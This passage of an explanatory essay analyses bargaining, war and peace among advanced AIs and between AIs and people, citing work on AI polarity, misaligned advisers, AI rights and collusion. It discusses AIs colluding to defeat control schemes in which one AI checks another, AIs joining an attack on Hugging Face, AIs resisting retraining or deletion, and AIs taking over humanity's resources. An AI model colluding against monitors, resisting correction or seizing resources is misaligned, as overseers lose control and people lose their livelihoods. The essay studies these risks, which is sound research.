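If North's AI and South's AI divide the seabed without a war, the two governments gain only because their AIs serve them. The fishermen from the third country may still lose their fishing grounds to mining. Whether AIs avoid conflict is a separate question from whether people benefit, so there are four possible cases.

| | An AI with real power cares about people | No powerful AI cares about people |
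|---|---|---|
| AIs at peace | People share in what the AIs gain by settling | People keep only what the AIs don't want or can't cheaply take |
| AIs in conflict | AIs fight partly on people's behalf, and people may die in the fighting | People are bystanders, though either side may want their help |

Peace between AIs is better for people when at least one of the AIs represents them. When none does, it is less clear that peace is better, because although a war could poison the farmland between two AIs, peace could let them turn all of it into data centres.

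### Why several AIs might be safer than one

In *The Polarity Problem*, a 2023 draft, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that people would probably be safer with several superintelligent AIs than with one. Suppose each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, the winner has a 10 per cent chance of being on people's side. If many AIs survive, about a tenth of them will be on people's side and can bargain for them. Even if most AIs are misaligned, people might gain some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

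If the friendly tenth of AIs also controls a tenth of the world's resources, people can expect a tenth of those resources on average whether the AIs fight or agree. Fighting gives people a 10 per cent chance of everything, while agreement gives them a near-certain 10 per cent. Anyone who mainly wants humanity to survive and live comfortably should prefer agreement, because a tenth is plenty for that. Someone who values the last galaxy as much as the first has less reason to prefer either.

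The argument also holds only if the AIs' faults are independent. If each AI independently has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65 per cent with ten AIs (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and over 99 per cent with fifty. But developers copy one another's methods, and a shared method that fails may fail in all fifty AIs at once. A group of fifty would then be no more likely to include an aligned AI than a single AI would be to be aligned.

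Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make an exception for long wars that nobody wins, in which people could die as bystanders even if many of the AIs were friendly. They accept that people might be safer gambling on a single AI if such wars were likely enough. Suppose people have a 60 per cent chance of surviving among several AIs if there is no long war, and no chance if there is. Several AIs are then safer than a single AI with a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, unless the chance of a long war is above 83 per cent. The 60 per cent figure is invented. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their conclusion tentative.

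### Advice from several misaligned AIs

People might benefit from having several AIs even if none of them is aligned. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a user, Alice, who consults several AIs before making a decision. The AIs know things she doesn't, but each wants to influence her choice. In one example, Alice is a doctor. Each AI wants her patients to recover but also prefers drugs made by its sponsor.

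Their key condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' utilities, plus a constant, comes close to Alice's own utility for every decision she might make:

*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *wₖUₖ* + *c* ≈ *U*(Alice)

None of the weights can be negative. Suppose three companies each sell one drug and each have their own AI. Each AI's utility is the benefit to the patient, plus 0.3 if Alice prescribes its company's drug. In the average of the three utilities, every drug gets the same bonus of 0.1, so the average ranks the drugs as Alice would. If the best treatment is exercise, which no company sells, it gets no bonus, and the average is biased against it.

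When the condition holds, the AIs can't all gain by keeping Alice ignorant. Suppose she is about to prescribe the wrong drug, and any one of the AIs could tell her enough to change her mind. The right drug would raise her utility, so it would also raise the AIs' average utility. At least one AI must gain by telling her, so their silence isn't a Nash equilibrium. Collina and colleagues prove that if a perfectly aligned AI could lead Alice to her best decision, she does just as well in every equilibrium among the misaligned ones. She does nearly as well if the average of their utilities only approximates hers.

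The paper also proves two similar results for less demanding settings. In the first, Alice doesn't plan strategically but honestly reports her current estimates throughout the conversation, and she usually but not always picks the option that looks best. In the second, she tests all the AIs and then uses only the one that helps her most. She does nearly as well this way as she would with an aligned AI, whatever the pattern of information.

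To see whether the condition is realistic, the researchers had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios using a prompt that stood in for a person's values. They made 100 AI "personas" by rewording the prompt. The best weighted average of the personas matched the original judgements much better than any single persona. They got the same result with film ratings, where they tried to match real people's average ratings instead of the prompt's judgements. A weighted average can always equal the best persona by giving it all the weight, so only the size of the improvement is informative. In a second experiment, they calculated equilibria for a simplified version of the game in which Alice picks one AI. She always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and sometimes much better.

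The personas differed only in wording, so many of their errors probably cancelled out, but an error that all the AIs share doesn't cancel. If every drug company gains when patients stay on medication for life, no average of their AIs' utilities will match the doctor's. Very capable AIs might well share some interests that conflict with people's, such as avoiding being switched off and getting more computing power. Alice also has the advantage that the AIs can get what they want only by influencing her decision, and people might lose that advantage.

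### Agreements that leave people out

AIs that can act without anyone's permission may settle with one another and give people very little. In Fearon's account, what a party gets from a settlement depends on how well it would do in a fight. Suppose two AIs that serve nobody are dividing 100 units of resources, some of which people now hold. If people fought both AIs, they would have a 1 per cent chance of winning everything, and the AIs would lose half a unit in the fighting. The AIs could expect 98.5 units from that war, so they would rather fight than leave people more than 1.5. People would accept less than that, because they would lose far more in a war than they could expect to win.

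People have more to bargain with while the AIs are still rivals. If human soldiers and factories would raise one AI's chance of defeating the other from 50 to 55 per cent, their help is worth about 5 per cent of what is at stake to that AI, whether it fights or uses the better odds to demand a larger share. Once the AIs have bound themselves to a settlement, or merged, neither needs human allies. The ability to make binding agreements, which prevents a war between AIs, could therefore also deprive people of their influence.

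Some plans for controlling advanced AI, such as having one AI look for faults in another's work, depend on AIs not making such agreements. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people can prevent collusion. He objects to treating every highly capable system as a mind with plans of its own. He argues that a system can design a machine or attack a proposed defence extremely well while working on a limited task with limited time and resources. People could use such systems to build strong defences before anyone makes a more dangerous AI. In his view, critics who rule this out should give an argument with explicit assumptions rather than just point to how clever the AIs would be.

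Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argues that if twenty AIs much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating, people shouldn't expect to stop them. He thinks the AIs wouldn't need similar values, because almost any two of them would rather share the universe than lose it. They could also predict one another's reasoning well enough to cooperate only with AIs that would cooperate in return. People couldn't join on the same terms, because they can't predict the AIs' reasoning that well. He grants that weaker AIs might fail to cooperate, but doubts that people could accomplish enough with them before stronger ones arrived.

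Much of this disagreement is about what kind of AI people will build. Yudkowsky's reply is convincing for AIs with lasting aims that a joint plot would serve, but less so for systems that do one task and stop. Drexler's position still depends on developers choosing such systems when more independent ones may be more profitable. It also depends on the barriers between systems holding, and such barriers failed when supposedly isolated agents joined in attacking Hugging Face.

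Even AIs with lasting aims might not all take the same side. If a few cared about people, they might ally with people against the rest. That would restore some of people's bargaining power, but it could also start the long war that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein fear.

### Competition without war

AIs could also keep the peace and trade honestly, yet gradually stop looking after people. An AI that spends part of its income on people has less to invest than one that doesn't. Over time, the AI that spends nothing on people may own a growing share of the world, even if neither attacks the other.

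How serious this is depends on whether spending on people grows with an AI's wealth or stays fixed. Suppose two AIs start with equal wealth and earn the same return every year, but only one gives 1 per cent of its wealth to people annually. After 100 years it owns 27 per cent of their combined wealth, and after 500 years less than 1 per cent. If people instead need a fixed amount, an AI that starts with 100 units, earns 10 per cent a year and spends 1 unit a year on them ends up at most about 10 per cent poorer than its rival. If both AIs started with only 12 units, the same spending would eventually leave it with about a sixth of its rival's wealth. A fixed cost is therefore a greater disadvantage when AIs are small, which fits Critch's worry about the early stages of the race.

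Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a December 2025 talk that competition doesn't have to destroy values people would recognise. Plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet the ocean contains many species instead of one perfect competitor. When one species spreads, others can do well by specialising against it. Competition also rewards cooperation, because a group that works together can beat individuals who don't. Millidge thinks human affection, fairness and anger at cheats arose this way, and that AIs that deal with one another repeatedly might develop something similar. They could even cooperate better than people do, since they may remember more and be able to inspect one another's reasoning.

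He lists conditions for this, including roughly equal power, gains from working together and a way to catch cheats. He also allows that AIs might be able to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, in which case they would not need general rules such as "don't steal".

The first condition is a problem for people because competition gives an AI reason to be fair to those who can help or punish it, and in time people may be able to do neither. Humans are a product of the kind of competition Millidge describes, and most have some capacity for kindness, but they still keep animals in factory farms. A society of AIs could likewise be honest and generous among its members while treating people badly. Millidge suggests that people might keep a place in it by connecting their brains directly to computers, but this would help only if it made them useful to the AIs.

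### Bargaining between people and AIs

The bargaining account of war applies to conflict between people and AIs as well as conflict among AIs. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers AIs with roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with people's. He expects the standard obstacles to a deal to be unusually large.

People and AIs would find it hard to agree on who would win a war between them. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to how it would do in a war, and no such war has ever been fought. Biological weapons that would kill people might not harm AIs. People might also be overconfident because they think of AIs as obedient tools and don't see them as parties to bargain with.

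AIs would probably be getting stronger, perhaps in sudden jumps, so people might want to fight early. Some obvious compromises would make this worse because they weaken one side in every later dispute. Accepting an off switch would weaken the AIs, and letting AIs improve themselves would weaken people.

Goldstein's third concern is that a war, once begun, would be hard to limit. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight an all-out one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore prefers to hold back only if it expects the other to. Human enemies can often rely on obvious stopping points, such as a river, a border or a ban on poison gas. They can also spare each other's cities. AIs may have no cities or civilians of their own for an enemy to spare, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

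Goldstein suggests better tests of what AIs can do, limits on how fast they improve, and more trade between people and AIs. He also proposes giving AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, or letting them take part in democratic politics. Some of these measures could backfire. For example, a territory would give AIs something to lose, but it would also give them a place to organise and arm. Elsewhere in the paper, Goldstein suggests that varying the designs of AIs might make it harder for them to act together.

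Goldstein's model has two sides, people and AIs, although he allows that the AIs might be many different systems. If their values differ, some may have reason to side with people. A friendly AI could tell people how strong the others were, which would remove some of the uncertainty that worries him. But people would have to know which AI to believe, because an unfriendly one could claim to be doing the same.

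### Legal rights for AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should let advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies already can. These rights would give AIs a reason to keep the peace with people whether or not the AIs care about them.

Under present law, developers own their AIs and can delete or retrain them. Salib and Goldstein expect a company to replace an AI that shares 40 per cent of its goals with one that shares 80 per cent. The first AI can foresee this and has reason to resist. Threatening to punish it does little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which people and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. Each side receives a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000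 and the other gets nothing.

In their model, a right not to be deleted could keep the peace, but only if there is enough to divide. People could still make AIs work for them but would have to treat them better, so that people get 3,500 and the AIs 1,500. The AIs would rather obey than fight for 1,000, and people would rather have 3,500 than the 3,000 they get by leaving the AIs alone. Both sides can do better only if there is more than 4,000 to divide, so if a lone attacker could get only 3,999, no such right could keep the peace. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because whatever it gives the AIs comes out of people's share.

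Trade can benefit both people and AIs. People might give an AI computing time in return for a cancer cure, and a court could enforce the deal. But it could not enforce a promise not to exterminate the other side, because nobody on that side would be left to sue. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on many small contracts whose future value both sides would lose in a war. Rights would also give AIs property that courts could take away, so legal penalties might then deter them.

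Adding trade to their first table shows roughly how much of it peace would need. If peace brings each side an extra 100 a year from trade, after 20 years peace is worth as much as the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. Beyond that, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. So in this simple version, trade makes peace possible, but each side still has to trust that the other wants it.

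In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Seth Herd objected that AIs with property rights would soon own everything. Salib answered that people could still find work even if AIs were better at every task. He imagined an AI that wants to find prime numbers and has a limited supply of chips. Instead of using a chip to run a robot that maintains its servers, it might use the chip to find primes and pay people to do the maintenance. It could pay them with something they value highly and it can make cheaply, such as a vaccine. People might own only a small share of the world and still be very rich by today's standards, much as South Korea grew rich by trading with larger economies.

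Herd replied that this works only while chips and electricity are scarce. A factory can make new AI workers like other goods, and once a new worker costs less than a person's food and land, nobody will hire the person. Salib conceded that there are no guarantees. He said people may be doomed if the cheapest way for AIs to get more electricity is to cover the Earth in solar panels. Herd thought the proposal could still be useful for the first few AIs if the rights didn't extend to unlimited copies and the law capped how much the AIs could own.

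His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an AI that respects property only because it can't yet win a war may use the peace to get stronger, and attack when it no longer needs people. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, though they think this covers a wide range. An AI that could overpower humanity at no risk would have little to fear from war and might have nothing to gain from trade.

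People's property might be safer if several AIs hold power than if only one does. A weaker AI may want a rule against seizing what others own, because it could be the next victim. It may also want to stop a stronger rival from growing by taking people's land and factories. People would benefit if the rule covered them. But the AIs could agree on a rule that protects only AIs, and divide what people own among themselves so that none gains an advantage over the others.
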